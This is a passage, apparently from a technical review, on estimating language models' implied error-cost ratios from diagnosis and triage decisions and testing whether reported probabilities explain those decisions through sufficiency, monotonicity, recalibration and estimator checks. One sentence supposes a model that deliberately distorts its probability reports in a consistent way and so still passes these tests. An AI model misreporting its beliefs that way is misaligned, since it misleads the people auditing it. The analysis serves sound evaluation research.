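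There are now two ratios to estimate, cFN/cFP and cD/cFP. The logit model also assumes that the odds between diagnosing and ruling out don't depend on whether deferral is available. Buchanan and Foster tested this property by adding a third portfolio that was clearly worse than the other two. On their index, where 1 means the odds between the original two stayed the same, scores ranged from 0.92 for Llama 3.1 8B to 0.12 for Gemma 4 31B. Deferral is often a sensible choice, unlike the third portfolio, so the result doesn't apply directly. But it is a reason to be careful about applying a cost ratio estimated with three options to a question that offers two.

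### How well the fitted costs explain the decisions

Yamin and colleagues estimated the costs for each of their four models on the four diagnosis tasks. They combined these costs with each elicited probability to find the action with the lowest expected cost, then counted how often the model had chosen it. The table gives these shares, along with the results when they used costs the models stated themselves and when they put a probability in the decision prompt.

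| Model | Stated costs, general | Stated costs, per patient | Fitted costs, baseline | Fitted costs, own probability supplied | Fitted costs, reference probability supplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Minimal | 24.2% | 28.0% | 82.2% | 86.9% | 89.8% |
| GPT-5 High | 58.0% | 57.9% | 74.6% | 100.0% | 99.2% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 54.8% | 60.4% | 61.3% | 85.0% | 90.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 41.2% | 32.4% | 73.1% | 94.5% | 98.8% |

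At baseline, the fitted costs match between 61% and 82% of decisions. Picking one of three actions at random would match a third, so the elicited probabilities and a single set of costs appear to explain many of the model's decisions. A tougher comparison would be to always guess the model's most common action, since that guess would also match most decisions if the model nearly always did the same thing.

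This matters because in some settings the models deferred almost every time, so their estimated deferral cost was close to zero. GPT-5 Minimal's match rate on diabetes was 98.6%, which probably reflects near-constant behaviour more than careful weighing of probabilities. Constant deferral also makes it hard to estimate the balance between false positives and false negatives, since the estimate of cFN/cFP has to come from the patients for whom the model did not defer, and there may be only a handful of them. These patients play the same role as those near the threshold in the earlier table.

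Yamin and colleagues interpret the near-zero deferral cost as a strong aversion to diagnostic error, but there are also more ordinary explanations. Nothing in the prompt suggests that deferring has a downside, and a doctor who knew only a patient's age group and a few test results might reasonably want more information. The model may also be copying the prompt's sample reply, which is included to show the required layout and answers "No" to whether the model can decide.

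### The costs that models state

An easier way to learn a model's priorities would be to ask for them, which Yamin and colleagues did in two ways. In the general version, they told the model that it was helping to design a system for diagnosing the condition and asked for the relative costs of a false positive, a false negative and a deferral. In the other version, they described a particular patient first. They did not ask for a diagnosis in either version.

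These stated costs matched 24% to 60% of the models' decisions. All four models stated a higher cost for false negatives, relative to false positives, than their decisions implied. Yamin and colleagues conclude that models describe their own objectives poorly.

The question asks what the costs *should* be, so the model's answer may not be a description of how it decides. A doctor could say that missing a heart condition should count as ten times worse than a false alarm, and admit that their own decisions don't follow that ratio. The results show that an analyst cannot use the stated costs in place of the fitted ones, but a fair test of self-knowledge would ask the model to predict its own decisions.

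The fitted costs also have an advantage because Yamin and colleagues chose them to explain the same decisions on which they scored them. Surprisingly, the fitted costs sometimes did worse. On heart disease, Llama's per-patient costs matched 68.0% of its decisions, while its fitted costs matched only 49.5%. This can happen because maximum likelihood selects the costs that make the whole set of decisions most probable, which are not always the costs with the most exact matches. The result suggests that the logit model described Llama's behaviour badly on that task. By contrast, GPT-5 Minimal's fitted costs on diabetes matched 98.6% of its decisions, while both kinds of stated costs matched 0%. This pattern would be expected if the model deferred on nearly every patient but its stated costs never made deferral the best choice.

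Gu, Wang and Han (2025), in *Alignment Revisited*, found similar gaps outside medicine. They asked models about general principles, such as whether language models should avoid gender stereotypes about jobs, then gave them concrete choices, such as whether a nurse who walks into a room is "she" or "he". How often a model favoured a principle changed by an average of 0.37 for GPT-4.1 and 0.36 for Gemini 2.0 Flash, on a scale from 0 to 1. Small changes to a scenario often reversed the model's choice.

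### Putting a probability in the decision prompt

If the elicited probability doesn't fully explain a decision, one remedy is to put a probability in the decision prompt so that the model has to use it. Yamin and colleagues did this with the model's own estimate from a separate conversation and with a reference probability. The reference probability was calculated from patient records for heart disease and diabetes, and from probability models specified by clinicians for the two childhood conditions. Whichever probability is used, the prompt states only that it "has been estimated", without identifying whose estimate it is.

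The share of decisions that matched the fitted costs rose to between 85% and 100%. At baseline, the model has to estimate the probability again when it decides, and this estimate may differ from the one it gave to the belief prompt. Supplying the number removes that difference, which would explain part of the increase. Some of the apparent inconsistency at baseline may therefore come from unstable probability estimates rather than unstable priorities.

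However, the fitted costs also changed. The models deferred less often, as if deferral had become worse relative to an error. Consistency generally rose, but GPT-5 Minimal's match rate on diabetes fell from 98.6% to 72.0% when the prompt included its own probability. This is probably because it stopped giving the same answer for almost everyone, which made its decisions harder to predict.

Yamin and colleagues then tested whether a supplied probability changes only the model's belief. They scored decisions against the patients' true conditions under several sets of benchmark costs. For each model and task, they simulated a decision-maker with the model's elicited probabilities and its baseline costs, replaced the probabilities with the reference ones, and calculated how much the total loss should fall. They compared this prediction with the actual fall when the real model received the reference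 probabilities.

The correlation between predicted and actual improvement was −0.26. Models predicted to gain the most from better probabilities gained, if anything, slightly less than the others. When the simulation also switched to the costs fitted to the new decisions, the correlation rose to 0.75. Those costs were estimated from the same decisions whose effect was being predicted, so some improvement was inevitable. Still, the negative first correlation is hard to reconcile with the idea that the number updates a model's belief but does not change its priorities.

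The first prediction can fail. For example, a model with a false-positive cost of 1, a false-negative cost of 5 and a deferral cost of 0.05 should defer whenever the probability is between 0.01 and 0.95. Correcting a patient's probability from 0.10 to 0.20 should therefore make no difference, because both are well inside that range. If the real model rules out the condition instead of deferring when the prompt gives 0.20, the change comes from its willingness to commit to a decision, which the simulation held fixed.

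The sample reply may partly explain why the model defers less when the prompt supplies a probability. In those prompts, the sample answer to whether the model can decide is "Yes", while in the baseline prompt it is "No". A model that copies the sample would therefore defer less even if it ignored the probability. Repeating the experiment with identical samples would show how much of the effect is due to the probability.

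For these reasons, the supplied-probability prompt can't replace separate belief and baseline-decision prompts. It measures how a model decides when given a risk estimate. That might be useful to a hospital that already uses a risk calculator, but the resulting cost ratio doesn't describe the advice a patient gets from a model that knows only the symptoms.

### When a decision question sounds like a factual one

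The diagnosis prompts ask whether a patient has a condition and define "yes" as meaning that the patient is likely to have it. Many people would read this as a request for the more probable answer. A model that reads it this way will answer "yes" if its probability for the condition is above 0.50 and "no" if it is below, regardless of how it would weigh the harm of a missed diagnosis. The analyst will then infer a cost ratio of 1 and conclude that the model treats both errors as equally bad, even though its answers didn't take the harm of either error into account.

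This reading would also help explain the gap between stated and fitted costs. A question about costs brings up harm, so a model naturally gives missed disease a high weight in its answer. A question about what is likely doesn't bring up harm, so the same model could still answer the diagnosis question with a threshold of one half.

The triage prompt is less open to this problem because it asks what the patient should do. "Should I be admitted to the emergency room now?" makes sense even when an emergency is unlikely, and a "yes" at a probability of 0.10 can be cautious without being false. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026) likewise asks whether a patient should be tested for chronic kidney disease, not whether the patient has it. An analyst could check a doubtful prompt by asking about the same patients in both forms. If the implied cost ratio stays near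 1 for the factual question but rises for the question about action, the ratio near 1 reflects the wording.

### Errors in the elicited probability

A systematic error in the reported probabilities biases the estimated costs. Suppose a model refers patients when it puts their chance of an emergency at 0.20 or higher, which corresponds to a cost ratio of 4. If its replies to the belief prompt halve the odds, it will report 0.11 for patients at that threshold. The analyst will then infer a ratio of 8, overestimating by a factor of two the weight the model gives to missed emergencies relative to unnecessary referrals.

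Random errors in a model's reported beliefs can also distort the estimate, even if they average zero. Suppose a model's beliefs about a group of patients average 0.50 with a standard deviation of 0.20, and it refers anyone above 0.30. Its reports add a random error with a standard deviation of 0.10. If both distributions are normal, the model's actual belief about patients with a report of 0.30 averages 0.34, because beliefs closer to the group average are more common. The model therefore refers more than half of these patients. It refers exactly half at a report of 0.25, so an analyst who takes that as the threshold estimates a cost ratio of 3 instead of 2.33.

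Yamin and colleagues ran two checks for this kind of error in the May study. In the first, they added random noise to the elicited probabilities and estimated the costs again. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.05, which changed the probabilities by about 10% on average, typically changed the baseline cost ratios by no more than 2.5%. This result is reassuring, but the test was not severe, because the models' answers already vary by about twice as much as the added noise when a question is repeated.

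The second check was the switch to five-answer means, which reduces the noise already present. In the example above, averaging would lower the estimated ratio by 18%, from 3 to about 2.45, but the actual ratios typically changed by less than 2%. Random error seems to have done little harm in these tasks, although a model that almost always defers will have a deferral cost near zero whatever probabilities the analyst uses.

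Neither check would detect the halved odds. Averaging five reports that are all too low gives a mean that is too low. Smolin and Wilder instead treat the elicited probability as an imperfect measurement of a hidden belief, which they infer from sixteen different answers about each case. For the best models, a single elicited probability had over 90% of the predictive power of the belief inferred from the other answers. For weak models it had much less, so cost ratios based on their probabilities deserve less trust. But Smolin and Wilder fix the scale of the hidden belief by assuming that reported probabilities are right on average, so a systematic distortion would affect their thresholds too.

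### Preferences between outcomes

Another line of research avoids probabilities by asking models which of two outcomes they prefer. The best-known example is *Utility Engineering* (2025), where the outcomes include a 10% fall in global poverty and the gift of a horse. The researchers fit a *Thurstonian* model to many of these choices, treating the utility of each outcome as a random draw from a bell curve. They found that larger language models had more consistent preferences.

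Because the question presents each outcome as certain, the analyst doesn't need to know the model's beliefs. That removes the main difficulty with baseline decisions, but the analyst can't tell from the answers how the model would weigh a 20% risk of one outcome against an 80% risk of another. The answers may not predict other behaviour either. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, fitted utilities for seven models and predicted their choices in new pairs with an average accuracy of 94%. They then gave the models writing tasks and promised that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the work was judged the best.

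The models wrote better text for an outcome they had ranked highly than for one they had ranked low in 51.2% of comparisons, which is no better than chance. They were able to do better, since a direct appeal to try hard produced the better text in 76.8% of comparisons. An implied cost ratio is more closely connected to behaviour because it comes from the kind of decision it describes. An analyst would still have to test whether a ratio estimated from questions about colic also predicts the same model's decisions about emergency referrals.

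## Testing whether the probabilities account for the decisions

An implied cost ratio describes a model's priorities only if the model bases its decisions on the probability it reports. The match between decisions and fitted costs tests this only indirectly, because a poor match can have other causes. *Do LLMs Act Like Rational Agents?* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) introduces a check that doesn't require knowing the model's costs. The paper, later revised and renamed *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, also contains the belief prompt and the four diagnosis tasks already described.

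Yamin and colleagues test whether any roughly rational agent, whatever its preferences, could hold the reported probabilities and make the same decisions. If no such agent could, the probabilities are not the model's beliefs in the decision-theoretic sense. The test uses the elicited probability for each patient, the model's decision in a fresh context, and whether the patient had the condition. It therefore requires patients whose true condition is known, which estimating a cost ratio does not.

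### A roughly rational agent

Requiring a model to always take the action with the highest expected utility would be too strict, since a single lapse would fail the test. The first version of the paper allowed for lapses by adding random error to the value of each action. The revision uses a broader class of agent, the *perturbed utility maximiser*, which chooses how often to take each action so as to maximise expected utility minus a penalty. The penalty depends on those frequencies and is usually larger when the agent favours one action heavily. The size of the penalty has the same role as s in the logit model.

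Let u(a,1) be the utility of action a if the patient has the condition, and u(a,0) the utility if not. At probability p, the expected utility of the action is

v_a(p) = p × u(a,1) + (1 − p) × u(a,0)

If q_a is the probability of choosing action a, the agent picks the pattern q that maximises

[sum over all actions a of q_a × v_a(p)] − C(q)

Here C is the penalty function, which is the same for every patient. The definition requires only that C be strictly convex, meaning that the penalty for a blend of two different patterns is always lower than the average of their separate penalties.

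The logit rule is a special case, with the penalty C(q) = s × (sum over all actions of q_a × log q_a). Suppose p is 0.30, s is 1, a false positive has a utility of −1 and a false negative has a utility of −5. The expected utility is −0.70 for diagnosing the condition and −1.50 for ruling it out. Always diagnosing gives a total, expected utility minus C(q), of −0.70. Choosing each action half the time has an expected utility of −1.10, but subtracting the negative C(q) adds 0.69, for a total of −0.41. Diagnosing 69% of the time gives the highest total, −0.33, and the logit formula gives the same rate for these utilities.

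A different penalty could measure how far the pattern departs from a default, such as a habit of deferring. If it uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions, the probability of each action is proportional to its default frequency times exp(v_a(p)/s). The analyst doesn't have to choose a penalty, because the conditions below hold for every penalty and every set of utilities.

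### Sufficiency

The patient's details affect this agent's choices only through p. Two patients with the same p face the same pattern of choices, and whether one of them gets a diagnosis is then a matter of chance, unrelated to their true condition. So among patients with the same probability, those the agent calls ill should be ill exactly as often as those it calls well:

Pr(ill, given p and the decision) = Pr(ill, given p)

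Suppose a model reports a 0.30 probability of illness for each of 100 patients, and calls 50 of them ill and 50 well. If 30 of the 100 are ill, sufficiency implies about 15 in each group. If there are instead 22 ill patients in the group it calls ill and 8 in the group it calls well, someone who knew the decisions could replace 0.30 with 0.44 for the first group and 0.16 for the second. The model's decisions therefore contain information about these patients that its reported probability omits. A calibration check would miss this, because 30% of the patients with a reported probability of 0.30 are ill.

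The omission affects the implied cost ratio. An analyst who sees the model's decisions split evenly at 0.30 will put the decision threshold there and infer a ratio of 2.33. If the model was deciding as though the chances were 0.44 and 0.16, its threshold could be anywhere between those numbers, and its cost ratio anywhere from 1.27 to 5.25.

One way to measure the size of such a violation is the *log-loss*, a penalty equal to minus the logarithm of the probability that the forecast gave to what happened. Forecasting 0.30 for all 100 patients gives an average log-loss of 0.61. Using 0.44 and 0.16 instead reduces it by 8%, to 0.56.

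Unusual attitudes to risk can't explain a violation. Yamin and colleagues prove that sufficiency also holds for agents that follow *prospect theory*, in which people weigh losses more heavily than gains and distort probabilities. Such an agent may treat 0.30 as 0.40, but it does so for every patient at 0.30, so its decisions still don't separate the ill from the well among those patients.

Passing the test proves much less than failing it. Yamin and colleagues give the example of an agent that reports a random number and then chooses an action at random. Its decisions would be unrelated to who is ill, whether or not we took its reports into account, so it would satisfy sufficiency perfectly. A model could also pass by calling patients ill whenever the last digit of its reported probability was odd, because its decisions would depend only on the report.

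A model also passes if it always reports the true probability given the patient's description, because neither the description nor any decision based on it could improve on that probability. Such a model could diagnose only the men and still satisfy sufficiency. Sufficiency therefore fails only if the reported probabilities could be improved and the decisions contain some of the missing information.

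### Monotonicity

The odd-digit model fails a different requirement. Diagnosing becomes more attractive relative to ruling out as the probability of illness rises, so a roughly rational agent with only these two actions should never diagnose less often at a higher probability. A model that diagnoses 20% of patients with low probabilities, 60% of those in the middle and 40% of those with high ones violates this requirement, because its diagnosis rate falls from 60% to 40%.

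With three or more actions, the share of a particular action may rise and then fall. Deferral, for example, is often most attractive in the middle of the range. The general condition uses the difference

d_a = u(a,1) − u(a,0)

which is how much better or worse an action turns out if the patient has the condition than if they don't. With costs of 1 for a false positive, 5 for a false negative and 0.4 for a deferral, d is 1 for diagnosing, 0 for deferring and −5 for ruling out. The average of these differences, weighted by how often the agent takes each action, must never fall as p rises:

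m(p) = sum over all actions a of q_a(p) × d_a

The proof is short. Suppose the agent chooses pattern q at probability p and pattern q′ at a higher probability p′. At p it must do at least as well with q as with q′, and at p′ at least as well with q′ as with q. If we add these two inequalities, the penalties cancel, because each pattern has the same penalty at both probabilities. What remains is

(p′ − p) × [m(p′) − m(p)] ≥ 0

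so m(p′) can't be lower than m(p). When the unknown has more than two possible states, the corresponding condition is *cyclic monotonicity*. It means that no exchange of choice patterns around a cycle of beliefs can raise the total expected utility.

An analyst doesn't know d, so the test has to look for any values of d that would make the observed choices consistent. Yamin and colleagues do this with a *linear programme*, a standard method for maximising a quantity subject to linear constraints. They sort patients into bins by reported probability and calculate the share of each action in each bin. Adding a constant to every d, or multiplying them all by a positive number, doesn't change whether m rises, so they can set the lowest d to 0 and the highest to 1. The programme then finds the largest margin γ for which

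m(next bin) − m(this bin) ≥ γ

for every pair of neighbouring bins in which the shares differ. It repeats the search with every possible choice of lowest and highest action and keeps the best margin.

For example, suppose a model makes these decisions:

| Reported probability | Diagnose | Defer | Rule out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0% | 30% | 70% |
| Middle | 20% | 60% | 20% |
| High | 70% | 30% | 0% |

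With d set to 1 for diagnosing, 0.5 for deferring and 0 for ruling out, m is 0.15, 0.50 and 0.85. It rises by 0.35 each time, and no other values of d give a larger minimum increase. The margin is positive, so the choices are strictly monotone even though deferral rises and then falls.

A margin of zero means the choices are only weakly monotone. Suppose diagnoses stay at 20% in three successive bins while deferrals go from 50% to 30% and back to 50%, with rule-outs making up the difference. In this case, m avoids falling only if deferring and ruling out have the same d. Some changes in the model's choices then leave m unchanged, which cannot happen for an agent with a strictly convex penalty. A negative margin means that no values of d keep m from falling. In the two-action example with shares of 20%, 60% and 40%, the best margin is −0.20.

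The first version of the paper used a simpler test that compared two actions at a time. That test assumes that the odds between two actions don't depend on which other actions are available. The linear programme doesn't need this assumption, which several models in Buchanan and Foster's portfolio experiment clearly violated.

### What a pass would license

Yamin and colleagues prove that if the data meet both sufficiency and monotonicity, some perturbed utility maximiser whose beliefs equal the reported probabilities would produce the same joint pattern of probabilities, decisions and outcomes. They also prove that no such agent exists if either condition fails. For this theorem they relax the requirement on the penalty slightly, so that the penalty for a blend of two patterns may equal the average of the penalties for the two.

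The proof that the conditions are enough constructs an agent that, at each reported probability, takes each action as often as the model did. Monotonicity ensures that some penalty C makes these frequencies optimal, by a theorem of R. Tyrrell Rockafellar. Sufficiency ensures that an agent using only the probability will reproduce the observed relationship between decisions and outcomes. The linear programme also restricts the agent's preferences by requiring at least two actions to have different values of d. Some restriction is needed because an agent indifferent to every outcome could make any decisions.

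A model that passes is *observationally equivalent* to such an agent on the task tested. An analyst may then describe its decisions on that task as resulting from its reported probabilities and some set of preferences. Passing does not show how the model arrives at its answers internally, or whether the same description would fit its decisions on another task.

The preferences may also be perverse. A model that consistently diagnosed healthy patients and cleared sick ones could pass, because the linear programme tries each action as the one with the highest d. An analyst should look at the values of d as well as the margin.

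Passing these tests also doesn't confirm the values of the reported probabilities. When the unknown has only two states, sufficiency depends on which patients share a reported probability, and monotonicity depends on the order of the probabilities. Halving the odds in every report doesn't change the grouping or the order, although in the earlier example it led an analyst to infer a cost ratio of 8 instead of 4. A model that deliberately distorted its reports in a consistent way could pass for the same reason. A model can also pass when its probabilities conflict with each other, so Yamin and colleagues ran the iterated-expectation check separately.

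### Results for four models

Yamin and colleagues applied the tests to the same four models and four diagnosis tasks as before. They ran each model five times on each task's 200 cases, which gave 1,000 records for each of the 16 pairs of model and task. For heart disease, they chose cases spread about evenly over the range of true probabilities. This sample includes more patients with uncertain diagnoses than a typical clinic would see, and decisions about these patients are the most informative.

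Yamin and colleagues tested sufficiency by estimating the *conditional mutual information* between the decision and the true condition. This is how much learning the decision reduces uncertainty about the condition, on average, for someone who already knows the reported probability. It is zero if sufficiency holds and 0.048 in the example of the 100 patients, using natural logarithms. The 95% confidence interval was entirely above zero for all 16 pairs, so they rejected sufficiency in every case.

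Knowing the decision also improved predictions of the patient's true condition, on average by about 5–6% for three of the models and 15% for Llama. The confidence interval for the gain was entirely above zero in only eight of the 16 pairs, so half of the rejections came without a clear predictive gain.

The first version of the paper measured the gain in the opposite direction, by adding the true condition to a statistical model that predicted the decision. The table gives the estimated conditional mutual information, then this gain as a percentage reduction in log-loss.

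| Model | Heart disease | Colic | Fever | Diabetes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Minimal | 0.15; 16.4% | 0.22; 14.8% | 0.14; 12.7% | 0.02; 2.8% |
| GPT-5 High | 0.08; 4.2% | 0.19; 11.5% | 0.09; 4.7% | 0.05; 0.2% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.07; 3.0% | 0.42; 0.6% | 0.33; 8.4% | 0.27; 12.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.07; 4.5% | 0.17; 0.9% | 0.21; 22.8% | 0.04; −2.4% |

A low estimate isn't always a good sign, because decisions that hardly vary can't reveal much about who is ill. GPT-5 Minimal has the lowest estimate on diabetes, where it seems to have deferred on nearly every patient.

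Monotonicity held far more often. The choices were strictly monotone in nine of the 16 pairs, weakly monotone in six, and non-monotone in one. In the first version's comparisons of diagnosing with ruling out, only Llama on diabetes had significant violations, which occurred in half of the comparisons between bins. Comparisons involving deferral had violations in eight of the 16 pairs, but some may be due to the assumption about available actions that the revision dropped. GPT-5 High had no violations in any comparison.

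The models generally diagnosed more often when they reported higher probabilities, but those probabilities left out some of what guided their decisions. Yamin and colleagues conclude that the departures from rational behaviour are mild for many tasks and models, and that elicited probabilities can be useful for understanding decisions once validated for the specific model and task.

### Rounding and random error

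A perfectly rational model would still fail the sufficiency test if it rounded its answers. Suppose it believes that half of a group of patients have a 0.27 chance of illness and half a 0.33 chance, but reports 0.30 for all of them. With a threshold of 0.30, it calls only the second half ill, so its decisions reveal which patients it believes are more likely to be ill. Sun, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *A Conditional Independence Test in the Presence of Discretization*, prove a more general result. Two related, normally distributed variables that are independent given the exact value of a third are not independent given only a rounded version of it.

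Language models round heavily, at least when they rate their confidence in their own answers. In *Beyond 0–100*, Dai and Wang (2026) asked six models for such ratings on a scale from 0 to 100. The three most common values made up between 78% and 92% of each model's replies, and no model used more than 28 of the 101 available numbers. Llama 4 Scout used 24 different numbers, most often 90. Estimates of a patient's risk may vary more, especially when the patients cover the whole range of probabilities, but models probably round them too.

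Random error in the reports has the same effect and is probably more important. Repeated answers to the belief prompt had a standard deviation of about 0.10, so a model could easily report 0.30 both for a patient whose typical estimate is 0.20 and for one whose typical estimate is 0.40. The table compares the resulting violations. In each row, the model has one belief about half the patients and another about the other half, the beliefs match the true frequencies of illness, and the model calls a patient ill if its belief is above 0.30.

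| Beliefs behind a report of 0.30 | Possible source | Reduction in log-loss from knowing the decision |
|---|---|---|
| 0.27 and 0.33 | Rounding to the nearest tenth | 0.4% |
| 0.20 and 0.40 | Random error of 0.10 | 4.0% |
| 0.16 and 0.44 | The example of the 100 patients | 7.9% |

Rounding to the nearest tenth is thus enough to violate sufficiency but far too weak to produce gains of 5% or more. Random error could account for a good part of these gains but probably not all of them, because the table assumes that every patient is close to the threshold. Patients far from the threshold get the same decision whatever the error, so they add nothing to the gain. Llama's average gain of 15% is especially hard to explain by random error, since its answers varied about as much on repetition as those of the other models.

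The rejection is still correct under these explanations, because a rounded or noisy number is not exactly the belief that guides the decision. But the test can't distinguish a model that reports its belief imprecisely from a more worrying one that estimates the risk one way for the report and another way for the decision.

### The choice of estimator

The claim that all 16 pairs violate sufficiency also depends on how Yamin and colleagues estimated the conditional mutual information. They used a nearest-neighbour method, which estimates how strongly variables are related from the distance between each record and the few most similar to it (here, three). They then calculated confidence intervals by *bootstrapping*, drawing new samples from the same data with replacement, so some records appear more than once.

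Holmes and Nemenman (2019), in *Estimation of mutual information for real-valued data with error bars*, warn against using bootstrapping with nearest-neighbour estimates of mutual information. Bootstrapping duplicates records, which a nearest-neighbour method treats as fine detail in the data, so the estimates are too high. They drew 200 points from a distribution whose true mutual information was 0.32 bits. Estimates from 20 fresh samples averaged 0.32 bits, but estimates from bootstrapped copies of one sample averaged 1.32. *A robust estimator of mutual information for deep learning interpretability* (2022) repeats the experiment with three neighbours, the number that Yamin and colleagues used, and again reports a bootstrapped average about four times the true value.

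The diagnosis data could contain many near-duplicates even before bootstrapping, because each case appears five times with the same true condition and rounding makes the probabilities coincide. For the predictive tests, Yamin and colleagues kept all repetitions of a case together when splitting the data into training and test sets. An interval for the mutual information would need similar grouping, because 1,000 records of 200 cases provide much less evidence than records of 1,000 separate patients.

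The result for Llama on colic suggests that at least some of the estimates are too high. Its conditional mutual information, 0.42, is the largest. If that estimate were correct, knowing a patient's true condition would cut an ideal statistical model's log-loss in predicting Llama's three-way decisions by more than a quarter. The actual reduction was 0.6%, with a confidence interval that included zero. A statistical model trained on limited data will miss some of the relationship, but these figures are consistent only if it missed nearly all of it.

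A more reliable test would compare the estimate with what chance alone produces. *Conditional independence testing based on a nearest-neighbor estimator of conditional mutual information* (2017) does this by shuffling one variable among records with similar values of the conditioning variable, because no theory describes how the estimator behaves in finite samples. The analyst would shuffle the decisions among patients with similar reported probabilities. This preserves the link between probability and decision but breaks any further link between the decision and the true condition. If the original estimate is larger than almost all the estimates from shuffled data, the violation is probably real. In the example of the 100 patients, fewer than one shuffle in a hundred would produce a gap as large as 22 against 8.

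Rounding makes this easier in one respect, because many patients then have exactly the same reported probability. *Local permutation tests for conditional independence* (2021) shows that when such repeats are rare, there is a limit to how well any valid test can detect a violation. However, the test then applies to the rounded report, not to the more precise belief that may underlie it.

Yamin and colleagues also considered whether the violations might come from patient details that affect the language model's preferences. In the first version, they gave the statistical model each patient's full description and the reported probability, then added the true condition. Adding the condition still improved predictions of the decision in 12 of the 16 pairs, by as much as 15.8% for DeepSeek-R1 on fever. They took this as inconsistency that the context doesn't explain.

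A simpler and more likely explanation for a gain at this stage is that the statistical model had not fully learned how the decisions depend on the description. The language model saw only the description, never the true condition, so among patients with identical descriptions, its decisions can be related to who is ill only by chance. Adding the true condition would therefore not improve a statistical model that had fully learned this dependence. The comparison can still show how far patient details account for the original violation. For Llama on diabetes, the gain fell from 12.3% to roughly zero once the description was included.

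### What recalibration changed

If the problem were only that the models' probabilities are too high or too low, correcting them should help. Yamin and colleagues tried *isotonic regression*, which replaces each reported probability with a value closer to the observed frequency of illness without reversing the order of any two patients. The estimated conditional mutual information remained above zero in all 16 pairs and rose in 15 of them, though only trivially for DeepSeek-R1 on diabetes.

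Recalibration could not have restored sufficiency in the example of the 100 patients. If it changed every 0.30 to 0.35, the same patients would still share a probability, and 22 of one group and 8 of the other would still be ill. More generally, Holmes and Nemenman note that relabelling a variable reversibly does not change mutual information.

The increases are harder to explain. For GPT-5 High on heart disease, the estimate rose from 0.08 to 0.33. Isotonic regression can't always be undone, because it merges neighbouring probabilities when the higher ones don't go with more illness. Merging would make the decisions more informative than before only if it removed useful information from the probabilities. It happens where the differences between probabilities seemed to carry none, so the true increase should be small. Merging also creates many more ties, which may be affecting the nearest-neighbour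 estimate.

Smolin and Wilder avoided both the nearest-neighbour method and the reliance on a single report. They tested sufficiency for nine mostly newer models on kidney-disease screening, the social deduction game Werewolf and forecasts of social-science experiments, using the hidden belief they inferred from all sixteen answers about each case. For patients with the same inferred belief, their measure is

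π × (1 − π) × |difference in the frequency of illness between the two decisions|

where π is the share of patients for whom the model chooses to act. They average this over all patients and divide by the overall frequency of illness. The example of the 100 patients gives 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.28 / 0.30, or 23%. For the most capable models, the average violation was below 5%. In the kidney data, where 18% of patients had the disease, a violation of 5% with evenly split decisions corresponds to a difference of under four percentage points.

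Some of this improvement may come from better models and some from combining sixteen answers, which reduces the effect of random error in any one answer. The inferred belief is also partly based on the decision being tested, which could hide part of a violation. Even so, the result fits the view that much of what a capable model's single reported probability fails to explain about its decisions is measurement error, which an analyst can reduce by asking more questions.

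## Stating what each error costs

Yamin and colleagues point out in the triage study that a remote clinic and a crowded emergency department may reasonably want different trade-offs between missed emergencies and needless visits. A utility prompt lets each state its own trade-off without retraining the model. This works only if the prompt fully describes how bad each kind of error is and the model can turn that description into decisions.

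### Wording the costs

One cost on its own doesn't determine a threshold. In their work on training, Yamin and colleagues use an example where the probability of the event is 0.30, a false positive costs 20 and a false negative costs 80. The expected cost is 0.70 × 20 = 14 for acting and 0.30 × 80 = 24 for holding back, so the model should act. If the prompt leaves out the false-positive cost, the model should act only if that cost is below about 34. If it leaves out the false-negative cost, the model should act only if that cost is above about 47. In either case the model has to supply the missing number, so its decision again depends on its own priorities.

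The prompt should also specify what correct decisions cost. If a visit costs 1 even when the patient needs it, the cost ratio is lower than the ratio of the two stated numbers. Smolin and Wilder avoid this problem in their questions about social-science experiments by stating that correct decisions cost nothing.

The prompt asks the model to choose which of two experimental conditions researchers should test next, and tells it that a false negative is 19, 9, 4 or 2 times as bad as a false positive. These ratios correspond to thresholds of 0.05, 0.10, 0.20 and 0.33. Because a model could easily confuse the two terms, the prompt defines both.

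A loss table instead gives each mistake its own number, which makes it easy to add a third action. The May 2026 study by Yamin and colleagues uses a table with losses for a missed condition, a false alarm and a deferral. The prompt's wording has two weaknesses. It tells the model to consider the losses but not to minimise them, whereas the triage prompt asks for the lower expected cost. It also defines the total loss as the misclassification loss plus any deferral cost, and requires a yes-or-no answer even if the model defers. A literal reader could conclude that deferring and then guessing wrong incurs both losses. Deferral would then never be worthwhile, although the analysis counts the deferral loss in place of the other two.

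Payoffs include gains as well as losses. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, give a model 1 point for a correct answer, take away λ points for a wrong one and give 0 for abstaining. If the model's answer would be right, abstaining forgoes 1 point. If it would be wrong, answering loses λ. The cost ratio is therefore 1/λ, and the model should answer when its confidence is at least

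1 / (1 + 1/λ) = λ / (1 + λ)

With a penalty of 9, for example, the model should answer only if it is at least 90% confident.

### Mistakes at each step

A model can make a mistake when it estimates the probability, works out what the costs imply or chooses its answer. Any of these mistakes changes the cost ratio that an analyst infers from the decisions. The table shows how several possible mistakes change the inferred ratio when the prompt states a ratio of 10.

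| What the model does | Threshold, in terms of its elicited probability | Implied cost ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Follows the instruction | 0.09 | 10 |
| Doubles the odds of an emergency when the prompt mentions costs | 0.05 | 20 |
| Uses 1/r as the threshold instead of 1/(1 + r) | 0.10 | 9 |
| Swaps the two errors | 0.91 | 0.1 |
| Ignores the costs and keeps a default ratio of 2 | 0.33 | 2 |
| Works out the costs but answers whichever state is more likely | 0.50 | 1 |

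The second row is a mistake in the probability, the next three are mistakes in handling the costs, and the last is a mistake in the final choice. A single decision gives little evidence of which mistake the model made. If the elicited probability for the man with red urine is 0.20, the model refers him in the first three rows and keeps him at home in the last three.

Varying the stated ratio, r, helps show which mistake the model is making. The implied ratio stays at 2 if the model ignores the costs, falls as r rises if it swaps the costs of the two errors, and is always twice r if it doubles the odds. Using 1/r as the threshold instead of 1/(1 + r) makes little difference when r is high but a large one when r is low. At r = 2, the threshold is 0.50 instead of 0.33.

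### Measuring compliance

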